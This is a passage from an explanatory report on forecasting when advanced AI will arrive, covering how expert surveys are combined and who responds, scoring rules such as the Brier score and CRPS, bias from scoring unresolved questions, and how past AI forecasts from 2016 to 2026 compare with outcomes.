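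One drawback of a merged date is that no respondent was asked the merged question. The 50% year depends on giving the two questions equal weight, and a reader who cares about only one definition learns less from 2073 than from the separate dates. AI Impacts' own headline forecast has the same weakness to a lesser degree, because it already merges answers to fixed-years and fixed-probabilities questions.

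Whichever analysis people use, Adamczewski advises them not to quote the 50% year alone. He prefers to say that full automation has a 20% chance of becoming feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. His shorter version is that it will most likely become feasible between those years. "Most likely" here means a 60% chance, with a 20% chance that it comes earlier and a 20% chance that it comes later or never.

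### How much the respondents disagree

Adamczewski was most confident about showing how widely respondents differ, a change that doesn't affect the dates. On the merged question, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities between 1% and 60% for automation by 2048, so a quarter thought it almost impossible and another quarter thought it more likely than not. For 2103, the middle half ranged from 25% to 100%.

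The answers in years are just as spread out. Asked when HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing, 15% of respondents said 7 years or less and 15% said 50 years or more. For the automation of all occupations, 15% said 20 years or less and 15% said 200 years or more. Some of the overall spread comes from how the questions were worded, and Adamczewski suggests that a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" rather than divided.

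AI researchers seem to underestimate how much they disagree about when high-level machine intelligence will exist. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher on this, only 10% said "a lot" and 44% said "not much".

The published graph of the combined forecast can give a false impression of agreement, because it shows a narrow band around the average curve. The band is a 95% confidence interval, which estimates how much the average might have differed if AI Impacts had surveyed other researchers from the same population. It narrows as the sample grows, even if people disagree just as much. If answers about a given year had a standard deviation of 35 percentage points, the interval would extend about 3.2 points either side of the mean for the 461 people who answered about HLMI in 2022, and about 1.7 points for the 1,714 who answered in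 2023. Grace and colleagues warn about this in the caption to their graph, and Adamczewski notes that a band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the entire plot.

Averaging probabilities also widens the combined curve when forecasters disagree, because its variance is the average of the individual variances plus the variance of the individual means. If the two researchers who expected HLMI around 2035 and 2075 each had a standard deviation of 5 years, the combined variance would be 25 + 400 = 425, a standard deviation of about 21 years. Most of that uncertainty would come from their disagreement, and each researcher would be much less unsure than the combined curve suggests.

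*Forecast combinations* describes research showing that the extra width from averaging can correct overconfidence if each forecaster's curve is too narrow, but makes the average too wide if each curve is about right. Nobody knows which is true of AI researchers forecasting HLMI. Averaging also doesn't remove errors that the forecasters share, such as those from reading the same papers.

### Who answered

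The people an organization invites also affect the result. AI Impacts invites everyone who has recently published at its six venues, a rule outsiders can check but which leaves out people who don't publish. LEAP chooses its experts for their standing or their employer, and its superforecasters for their forecasting record. Murphy and colleagues surveyed experts, superforecasters and the public, so readers can see how the forecast depends on who makes it.

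In 2023 AI Impacts got 2,778 responses from 18,459 working addresses, a rate of 15%. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but the expected rate was only about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. The 15% rate is therefore not unusually low, but that doesn't make the sample representative. If those who answered gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance by some year, and those who didn't would have given it 40%, the average for everyone invited would be 0.15 × 50 + 0.85 × 40 = 41.5%.

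To compare the people who answered its survey with those who didn't, AI Impacts looked up public information about 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents, chosen at random. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and people in Asia were 84% as likely. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues found a smaller gender difference, with men making up 91% of respondents and 89% of non-respondents.

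These gaps distort the dates only if the missing groups have different expectations. Most characteristics AI Impacts checked made no significant difference to forecasts of HLMI. The main exception was region. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest, and they made up about 39% of the respondents whose region was known. If they responded at 84% of the average rate, their true share is about 46%, and correcting for this would make the average date less than a year earlier. However, the comparison by citations divided respondents into four groups of about 60, too few to detect a modest difference, and no public record shows whether someone declined because of their opinions about AI.

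Some researchers did decline for that reason. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and he objected that some asked respondents to assume HLMI would be built. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam later regretted taking part, because the survey asked about human extinction without saying how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation, as she usually does when strangers ask her for extra work. She suspected that senior people were less likely to answer, which the citation figures support, and she criticized AI Impacts for leaving out the main AI ethics conferences.

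Other critics pointed to the survey's funding. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for it, and AI Impacts has also received money from Effective Altruism Funds. Supporters of effective altruism have been prominent in warning that AI could destroy humanity.

Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied to critics on the AI Impacts blog in October 2025, arguing that the questions about extinction could have put off few people because the invitation didn't mention risk. About 15% of those who opened the survey left without answering anything, and most of them had probably not reached the page that mentions extinction. In 2022 she had tried invitations with different logos, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, known for its warnings about AI. Response rates hardly varied, though she admits this was not a careful experiment. In 2024 she asked non-respondents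 why they hadn't taken part. Twelve out of tens of thousands replied, and two of them wanted to prevent the consequences they expected from such research.

Grace wrote that funding for this kind of work is easy to find, so she had little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money went to respondents to reduce bias. That is a fair answer to the charge that funders bought a result. It doesn't settle whether people who already worry about AI choose different questions from people who don't, but the questions are public, so anyone can judge that.

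The critics focused mostly on the survey's estimates of extinction risk, and Grace's best evidence was also about those estimates. Respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of very advanced AI gave the same median risk, 5%, as everyone else. She reported no such comparison for the dates. The evidence that the dates are representative is therefore weaker, and consists mainly of the lack of large differences between the groups that AI Impacts could identify. Grace conceded that some bias may remain, and suggested measuring it by paying some people much more than $50 and checking whether the additional respondents answer differently.

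## Scoring forecasts before and after their dates

A survey could represent the views of AI researchers perfectly and still give the wrong date. To check its accuracy, an analyst has to compare the forecast with what happened. A scoring rule turns that comparison into a number, which can be averaged over many questions or used to rank forecasters.

### Three scoring rules

The Brier score for a single yes-or-no question is (p − x)², where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. A forecaster who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Squaring the gap penalizes one large miss more than several small ones.

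Some simpler rules reward dishonest forecasts. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a rule that awards points equal to the probability a forecaster gave to whatever happened. The chance of rolling a six with a fair die is about 17%. Someone who says 17% earns 0.72 points on average, while someone who says 5% earns 0.80. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) write in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that Brier was the first, in 1950, to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster couldn't exploit in this way.

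A proper scoring rule is one on which forecasters expect to do best by stating their true probability. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call it strictly proper if no other answer does equally well. To show that the Brier score is strictly proper, suppose a forecaster believes the chance is q but reports p. The forecaster expects a score of (1 − p)² with probability q and p² with probability 1 − q:

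q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term q(1 − q) comes from the uncertainty of the event, so the forecaster's report cannot change it. The other term, (p − q)², is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise, so a forecaster gets the lowest expected score by reporting honestly.

The logarithmic score is −ln(p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Like the log loss that Adamczewski recommends for fitting curves, it penalizes confident mistakes far more than squared error does. Moving from 99% to 99.9% improves the score by only 0.009 if the forecaster is right but worsens it by 2.3 if the forecaster is wrong. The same move worsens a mistaken forecaster's Brier score by only about 0.02. Giving 0% to something that then happens makes the logarithmic score infinitely bad, so Metaculus limits answers to between 0.1% and 99.9%.

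The logarithmic score of a date forecast depends only on p, the probability density at the true date, which is the slope of the cumulative distribution there. It therefore gives no credit for probability placed on nearby dates. If an event happens in 2024, a forecaster who put nearly all the probability on 2025 can score as badly as one who put it on 2045.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) does give credit for near misses. If F(t) is the forecaster's probability that the event has happened by time t, and T is the true date, then

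CRPS = ∫ [F(t) − 1(t ≥ T)]² dt

where 1(t ≥ T) is a step that equals 0 before the true date and 1 from then on. The score is the squared gap between the curve and the step, added up over time. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (2026) splits it into two integrals, one of F² up to the event and one of (1 − F)² after it. Forecasters pay for any probability they placed too early, and then for any probability still missing once the event has happened. The result is in years, and for someone who names a single date with certainty, it is the number of years by which they missed.

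Waghmare and Ziegel note that the CRPS is also the Brier score for the question "will it have happened by time t?", added up over every t, which makes it strictly proper. For AI milestones, the sum needs an end date. Otherwise, if a forecaster gave a 20% probability to "never" and the event happened, their penalty would grow by at least 0.04 a year forever.

### Two forecasters and one event

Suppose two forecasters, A and B, give probabilities in 2020 for the same AI milestone, which arrives in 2024. All dates refer to the end of the year.

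| Question | A's answer | A's Brier score | B's answer | B's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2022? | 20% | 0.04 | 5% | 0.0025 |
| By 2025? | 50% | 0.25 | 20% | 0.64 |
| By 2030? | 80% | 0.04 | 60% | 0.16 |
| Mean | | 0.11 | | 0.2675 |

At the end of 2022, only the question about that year has an answer, and B leads with a score of 0.0025 to A's 0.04. This lead doesn't show that A's probabilities were too high, because even if A's curve were exactly right, there was an 80% chance that the milestone would not have arrived by then, which would put B ahead. Until the event happens, whoever gave it the lowest probability leads, so a forecaster who gave 0% for every date would have beaten both A and B until 2024.

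The Brier score is still fair. If the true chance was 20%, A's expected score for 2022 was 0.16 and B's was 0.1825, so A would do better over many such questions. But with a single milestone, scoring early usually favors forecasters who expect it to arrive late.

When the milestone arrives in 2024, it settles the questions about 2025 and 2030 as well, and A has the better mean Brier score, 0.11 against 0.2675 for B. A also does better under the other rules. The mean logarithmic scores are 0.38 for A and 0.72 for B. If their curves are straight between their answers, starting from zero at the end of 2020, and the milestone arrives at the end of 2024, the CRPS up to 2030 is 1.17 years for A and 2.57 years for B.

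The three answers amount to a single test, because one arrival date settles them all. Had the milestone arrived in 2031, B would have scored better on every question, with a mean score of 0.13 against A's 0.31. The probability each forecaster gave to the period in which the milestone arrived is a better measure of the evidence. For 2023 to 2025, A gave 30% and B gave 15%. A reader who had trusted them equally should now favor A by two to one, which is far from conclusive.

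A third forecaster, C, says in 2020 only that "it will happen". Because C gives no date or probability, no scoring rule applies, and C can never be scored as wrong. If C makes ten such forecasts and three come true, C can claim to have been right three times out of three and say the other seven are still to come.

### Questions that are still open

Forecasters who give dates can also get a distorted record if an analyst counts only the questions that already have answers. Suppose A's curve gives an 80% chance by 2030 and is exactly right for each of 100 unrelated milestones. By the end of 2022, 20 of them have arrived and count as successes. The analyst leaves out the other 80, which are still open, and finds that events A called 80% likely happened every time. A looks too cautious, and someone who had said 100% for everything would have a perfect record.

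Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, simulated 100,000 events and an ideal forecaster who knew the true probability of each. The forecaster's probabilities appeared too low at every check before the last scheduled date and accurate only after it.

The effect also appears in real data. Lehmann collected 435,259 forecasts from Metaculus on 2,018 events with known outcomes. Only 35 of the events had a scheduled date after the data was collected, but including them raised the frequency of events relative to the forecasts by 1.47 percentage points. Metaculus corrects for this in its published record.

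AI forecasts are especially prone to this problem because many have distant dates. Dillon (2021), in *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, looked at 41 Metaculus questions about when AI events would happen. Seven had resolved, six of them earlier than predicted, which seemed to show that forecasters had underestimated AI. But across all 41 questions, forecasters had given 11 events at least a 25% chance of happening by the time of the analysis. Even using the lowest probability in each of Dillon's bands, about six of those 11 should have happened, and only four had. If anything, the forecasters had expected progress too soon, though the sample is small and commenters thought one of the open questions should already have resolved as a yes.

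Lehmann's remedy is to keep only forecasts whose scheduled dates have passed, even if that means discarding some whose outcomes are known. In the example, an analyst in 2024 would have to discard A's and B's answers about 2025 and 2030. This wastes information, so Lehmann prefers to collect a full curve from each forecaster, which allows scoring up to any date.

In *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026) at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology worked out how to score forecasts of when events will happen before all the events have happened. They stop the CRPS integral at the present and apply it to every event, whether or not it has happened. To compare methods, they simulated several forecasters and 10,000 products that break down after varying numbers of months. One forecaster used the best available information correctly,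 while another had the same information but expected breakdowns too soon.

After four months, about 21% of the products had failed. When Taggart and colleagues scored only those, the forecaster who expected failures too soon scored better, at 0.237 against 0.315 (lower is better). When they scored all the products up to six months, the best forecaster scored better, at 0.232 against 0.275.

*Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* (2021) explains why a scoring rule isn't proper if it scores past events over the whole curve and open ones only up to the present. The part of the curve after today counts only if the event has already happened, and then any value below 100% is penalized. Raising that part to 100% therefore can't hurt the forecaster's score, and it helps whenever the event has happened. Anyone who knew the scoring date in advance would do best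 to claim that the event was certain by then, whatever they believed.

Stopping the integral at the present is fair, but it can be slow to show which forecast is better. At the end of 2022, A scores 0.03 and B scores 0.002, where lower is better. At the end of 2024, when the milestone arrives, A scores 0.21 and B scores 0.02. A takes the lead only around the middle of 2025, because B's score keeps rising for having given too little probability to the milestone arriving by then. In Taggart and colleagues' simulation, a forecaster who expected breakdowns too late scored better at six months than a less well-informed but unbiased one (0.380 against 0.440), but worse at twelve months (0.943 against 0.920).

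Scoring a forecast up to the present also gives little evidence about the far end of its curve. The 2023 survey's forecast, for example, was a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2027. If HLMI hasn't arrived by the end of 2027, that forecast will have a Brier score of 0.01, while a forecast of 1% would have scored 0.0001. Both scores are nearly perfect, and neither would show whether the survey's median year of 2047 was better than 2147.

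Forecasters can also have a reason to misreport their beliefs when a question can resolve early. Metaculus gives the example of whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030, which can resolve "yes" early but not "no". Metaculus averages each forecaster's score over the time a question is open. If it stopped scoring on the day of the landing, forecasters could gain by saying nearly 100% at the start and lowering their forecasts later. It therefore assigns a score of zero to the remaining days up to the scheduled close.

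Impatience gives forecasters another incentive to misreport, as Hoga and Lehmann (2026) show in *Time preference effects in forecasting*. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event has a 20% chance of happening soon and a 30% chance of happening later but before the deadline. The organizers pay out as soon as the answer is known, and the forecaster values early money twice as much as late money. The 20% then counts double, so the forecaster minimizes 0.7(1 − p)² + 0.5p² and reports 58% instead of 50%. Hoga and Lehmann found strong evidence of this behavior in forecasting tournament data and concluded that such forecasts probably overstate the chance of early arrival. This incentive applies to tournaments that reward accuracy, so it can't explain the dates in the AI Impacts survey, which offered respondents $50 whatever they answered.

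### Calibration, sharpness and the size of a miss

A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. If a calibrated forecaster gives each milestone a probability of arriving by each year, about half of the milestones should arrive by their median years, and about a tenth by the years by which they were given a 10% chance. A single milestone can't test this, so A's win over B doesn't show whether either is calibrated.

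A useful forecast must be sharp as well as calibrated. Sharpness is how far a forecaster commits to particular outcomes or, for dates, how narrow the probability curves are. If 50 of 100 milestones arrive by 2030, a forecaster who gives every milestone a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated. So is one who gives 90% to 50 of them, of which 45 arrive, and 10% to the rest, of which 5 arrive. But the second forecaster separates the likely milestones from the unlikely ones and gets a better Brier score, 0.09 instead of 0.25 (lower is better).

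Three of the forecasters in Taggart and colleagues' simulation were calibrated and differed only in what they knew. The least informed gave every product the same wide curve and had a mean CRPS of 1.37 months. The other two had progressively narrower curves and scored 0.95 and 0.50 months. A narrow curve is an advantage only if the information behind it is good. If B had been certain of 2029, B's curve would have been very narrow but five years off.

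A five-year miss is a larger relative error when a milestone is a few years away than when it is decades away. At the end of 2020, A's median was five years away and B's was almost nine, and the milestone arrived after four. A was wrong by one year, or a factor of 1.25, and B by nearly five years, or a factor of 2.2. A forecaster who expected a different milestone in 40 years and saw it arrive in 35 would miss by five years, slightly more than B, but by a factor of only 1.14, less than A.

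The CRPS measures errors in years, so when an analyst averages it over near and distant milestones, the distant ones can dominate. An analyst who cares about proportional errors can score the logarithm of the waiting time instead, so that taking half as long as forecast is penalized the same as taking twice as long. Taggart and colleagues show that forecasters judged on their medians still do best by reporting them honestly if the analyst rescales time with any increasing function. The choice of scale can still change which forecaster scores best, since, as Waghmare and Ziegel point out, different proper scoring rules may rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data.

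Measuring error as a factor suits surveys that ask for a number of years. In a post for AI Impacts, Levermore (2023) scored the 2016 survey's forecasts for 32 tasks after five and a half years, then rescored them as if the researchers had named dates nearer or further away by a factor of 1.2 or 1.5. The original dates scored best.

Levermore had only three points from each forecast, and very few fell exactly five and a half years ahead, so he generally rounded down to the nearest stated probability. If researchers gave a task a 10% chance within three years and a 50% chance within ten, he counted 10%, whereas a straight line between the two points would give 24%. He acknowledged that rounding down penalized the researchers unfairly and that fitting a curve would have been better.

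### Scoring distant forecasts now

A forecast for 2047 can't be checked until then, but people need to decide sooner whose forecasts to trust. One option is to ask the same people about nearer events and use their accuracy on those as a guide. Sarma and colleagues recommend supporting forecasting tournaments on intermediate milestones, because almost no forecasting questions about AGI have been resolved.

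A near-term stand-in question helps only if people who disagree about the distant date also disagree about the stand-in. Suppose those who expect AGI by 2035 give some milestone a 70% chance by 2028, and those who expect AGI after 2060 give it 20%. If the milestone arrives by then, the odds shift toward the first group by a factor of 3.5. If both groups give it 50%, the outcome is no evidence for either group's view, however important the milestone is.

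Skill at forecasting near-term questions may also fail to carry over to distant ones. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) asked 172 questions, and 38 now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares participants' accuracy on those 38 with their estimates of various catastrophic risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so the most accurate forecasters were about as worried as the rest. The 38 questions covered mixed topics, including hydrogen prices and carbon capture, which reveal little about anyone's judgment of AI. The next group of questions comes due in 2030.

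Reciprocal scoring rewards people for predicting what another skilled group will forecast, so it can be used even if the event never happens. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, divide forecasters with good records into two teams that don't communicate, and pay each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median. In panel-judged resolution, by contrast, forecasters predict a verdict that people will give after the deadline.

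The method relies on each forecaster expecting the other team to be competent and hard-working. If so, the best guess at the other team's median is the forecaster's own best guess at the truth. Karger and colleagues admit that forecasters could also agree without doing any work. For example, if three people predict the deaths from pandemics over the next century and win a prize only for agreeing, they could all say zero. Karger and colleagues argue that one participant known to be diligent is enough to prevent this, provided everyone who does the research would reach the same answer.

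To test the method, they asked 1,284 people in June 2021 to forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. They offered one group prizes for accuracy and another group prizes for matching the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and awarded prizes in a control group at random. The table shows each group's median error relative to the control group's average, so a more negative number is better.

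| Group | Error of the middle estimate | Error of all five estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Prizes for accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Prizes for matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Prizes at random | −0.34 | −0.32 |

The reciprocal group did as well as the accuracy group on the main measure, slightly worse on the other, and better than the control group on both. Its members spent about as long on the survey as the accuracy group's did. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, a blog post on identifying skilled forecasters, likewise reports that scoring people on their predictions of a crowd's forecast works almost as well as scoring them against outcomes.

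Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, objects that the experiment's task was easier than the one the method requires. Members of the public were predicting the forecasts of superforecasters, whom they could assume to be much better informed. Two equally skilled teams predicting each other's forecasts might withhold information that only they have, or collude. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods for rewarding answers that nobody can check and concluded that the evidence was too weak to recommend using any of them yet.

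Karger and colleagues had anticipated the problem of private information. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. A forecaster who knows the fact should therefore use it. But the other team's median moves only if many of its members learn the fact and agree that it matters.

Their second study used two teams of experienced forecasters, who estimated how 13 policies would affect American COVID-19 deaths. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. In the follow-up survey, 7 of the 19 who completed it said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, by about 15% on average. Although the teams agreed closely about the policies, their combined median forecast for deaths in 2020 without any new policy was 280,000, and the actual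 number was just under 379,000.

That risk is greater for forecasts of AI dates, because forecasters read the same papers and watch the same releases. The experiment's questions came due within four weeks, so it doesn't show whether the method works for events decades away. Suppose a second group had scored A and B in 2020 against its own median forecast, a 25% chance of arrival by 2025. B's 20% would have scored 0.0025 and A's 50% 0.0625, so B would have looked far more accurate until the milestone arrived in 2024.

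## How dated forecasts have turned out

Some AI forecasts have passed their deadlines, so analysts can compare them with what happened. These forecasts cover narrow tasks, test scores, company revenue and news events, with horizons from a few weeks to about six years. None concerns human-level AI. Forecasters have done best on test scores one year ahead. Over longer horizons, they have mostly underestimated progress in language and mathematics.

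### Thirty-two tasks from the 2016 survey

In its 2016 survey, AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers when AI would be able to do 32 narrow tasks, such as folding laundry or writing Python code. In February 2023 Patrick Levermore of the research group Rethink Priorities checked which of these tasks AI had done and compared the results with the median forecasts of researchers who were asked to answer in years. The survey counted a task as feasible if a laboratory could build a system to do it within a year, so Levermore treated any task AI had publicly done by then, six and a half years after the survey, as feasible after five and a half.

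In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* (2023), Levermore judged that AI had done 10 of the 32 tasks, and estimated that the researchers had expected about 9. Their mean Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.21, against 0.25 for saying 50% every time. The first version of the post gave 0.19, which he later corrected. He calculated that the score would have been 0.26 (0.27 elsewhere in the post) if every date had been 1.5 times further away, and 0.29 if every date had been nearer by the same factor.

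The table groups the tasks by the probability he used for scoring, after rounding:

| Chance by early 2022 | Tasks | Tasks AI had done |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 |

The six successes in the first row account for about 70% of the total penalty. They include transcribing speech, writing Python code and answering open-ended questions. AI had not yet achieved four tasks that were given a 50% chance: winning at StarCraft, winning at Angry Birds, learning Atari games in 20 minutes, and folding laundry. Levermore concluded that AI had progressed faster than the researchers expected in text and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics.

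The researchers were therefore close on the total but much weaker on which tasks would come first. Their score, before rounding, was 0.2125. Someone who expected 9 successes but had no idea which tasks they would be could have given every task a 28% chance and scored 0.216, which is only slightly worse. Levermore judged the forecasts more favorably, because randomly shuffling the dates among the tasks gave a much worse score of 0.31. But a random shuffle puts confident forecasts on the wrong tasks, so it is easier to beat than a flat 28%.

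The score also depends on his judgment calls, which he admits were somewhat subjective. His 90% interval for the number of tasks achieved ran from 7 to 15. Each additional success among the tasks given a 10% chance would add 0.025 to the score, so two would raise it to 0.26, worse than saying 50% every time. One task that might count as a success is writing a high school essay that earns high marks, which he marked as not achieved less than three months after the release of ChatGPT. He also expected that his rounding had hurt the researchers' score, but drawing straight lines between their answers gives about 0.22, so more precise probabilities would not have helped them.

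Scoring the forecasts now would be more informative, because the researchers' median answers put the 50% year at 2026 or earlier for 28 of the 32 tasks, compared with eight by the date Levermore used. Some of their later dates look too late. They gave AI a 10% chance of being able to prove and generate theorems fit for top journals by 2026, and a 50% chance by 2066. AI has helped mathematicians solve hundreds of long-standing problems since September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026). A strict judge could object that people chose many of the problems and directed some of the work.

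### AI questions in the 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) collected forecasts from 169 superforecasters and domain experts between June and October 2022, and 38 of its questions had answers by mid-2025. The clearest failures reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* concern AI. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual results on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high school students.

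| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold medal by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave these outcomes about two and a half times the probability the superforecasters did, but both groups expected slower progress. The four results are not independent, because better language models helped with all of them. The Olympiad question also asked for a year and can be scored now only because AI won a gold medal early, so the early-scoring bias Lehmann described applies to it.

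Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations and was not statistically significant. The experts did better on AI, but their average probably didn't reflect this because they did worse on climate technology. Producing a kilogram of hydrogen with renewable electricity cost $7.50 in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tons that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts expected more technological progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate.

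Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned unlikely events or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat the trend rule.

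### One year ahead: the 2025 survey

AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked 421 people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. It recruited them mainly through social media and its newsletter. Most were early in their careers, and half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. Epoch AI compared their forecasts with the outcomes. Some respondents also gave a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer, and the last column shows how often it did.

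| Question | Value at the time | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
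| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

The respondents' forecasts for the five benchmarks were close to the outcomes, and their uncertainty was about right, since on average 81% of their ranges contained the outcome. The largest miss was on Cybench, where scores rose by 47 percentage points and the median forecast implied a rise of 27. Some respondents did not extend the existing trend. Others thought that laboratories would avoid publishing high scores because strong hacking ability would attract scrutiny.

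The near-perfect median forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported a score of about 24%, up from 2%. The median of the forecasts made before the announcement was roughly 30% below the eventual outcome, and the median of those made afterwards was roughly 10% above it. For OSWorld, the maintainers revised most of the tasks in July 2025, so the forecasts and the final result were not based on quite the same test.

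Revenue was almost twice the median forecast, although these respondents expected faster AI progress than most people do. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion was outdated, because the OpenAI part dated from August 2024. Epoch AI estimated that the companies' annualized revenue was $6.4 billion by the end of that year. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple, but tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion, and actual revenue grew by a factor of about 4.8. Public concern barely rose, partly because the spike in worry about jobs that some respondents expected did not happen.

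Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of the risks from its models. They gave a 60% chance of a rise for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The mean Brier score is 0.26, about the same as for a forecast of 50% on every question. Most of the penalty comes from the weapons question, where many respondents had doubted that models could give real help to people without expert training. A fourth question, on persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped the category.

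### Forecasts overtaken in 2026

AI systems exceeded several of the LEAP panel's forecasts from late 2025 and early 2026 within weeks. Between November 20 and December 20, 2025, the panel forecast the best score on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. A reader commented below the post that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five when the forecast implied two. The panel's forecast was too low, but on a test this small, solving three more problems can amount to several years of forecast progress.

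METR's task-completion time horizon moved almost as quickly. When the institute opened a survey on April 20, 2026, the longest task that any model could complete with 80% success took a person about 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On May 8 METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The chart reproduced in Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026) puts the same model at about 4 hours, which would exceed all three medians.

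The panel's median forecast of 3.4 hours implies that the measure would double about every seven months. That matches the long-run doubling time of 210 days that Greenblatt calculated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) for METR's measure at 50% success. But he also found a doubling time of about 135 days during 2025. At that rate, 1.5 hours in April would have become about 5.6 hours by the end of December.

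Newer models can probably complete much longer tasks. Naam cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, that the strongest available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Todd extrapolated this from Anthropic's index of its models' abilities, and METR considers its own measurements unreliable even for much shorter tasks. If he is even roughly right, the panel was also wrong about a later milestone. The median expert had expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037.

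Individual forecasters also underestimated progress. Ajeya Cotra, who placed third in the 2025 survey, published forecasts for 2026 on January 14. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), written the following month, she already considered her software forecasts much too conservative.

A forecast of the top test score at the end of a year can be proved too low before the year is over, but not too high. Records don't fall, so a score that passes the forecast in May settles the matter, while a score still below it could catch up by December. Reports of forecasts that AI has overtaken are therefore a biased sample, and a fair account has to include forecasts that turned out too high.

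Some projections for 2025 were faster than actual progress. Greenblatt had seen a case for very fast progress that year, which might have brought the 50% task-completion time horizon to eight hours by August. In August, METR measured 2 hours 17 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5. Commenters on tdo's *tdko's Shortform* (2025) compared GPT-5 with the trend lines published with the *AI 2027* scenario. One line projected a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of that month, but the best model scored about 75%, and the best score at the end of the year was 80.9%. Another projected an 80% task-completion time horizon of four hours by the end of 2025, a level that AI approached only in May 2026.

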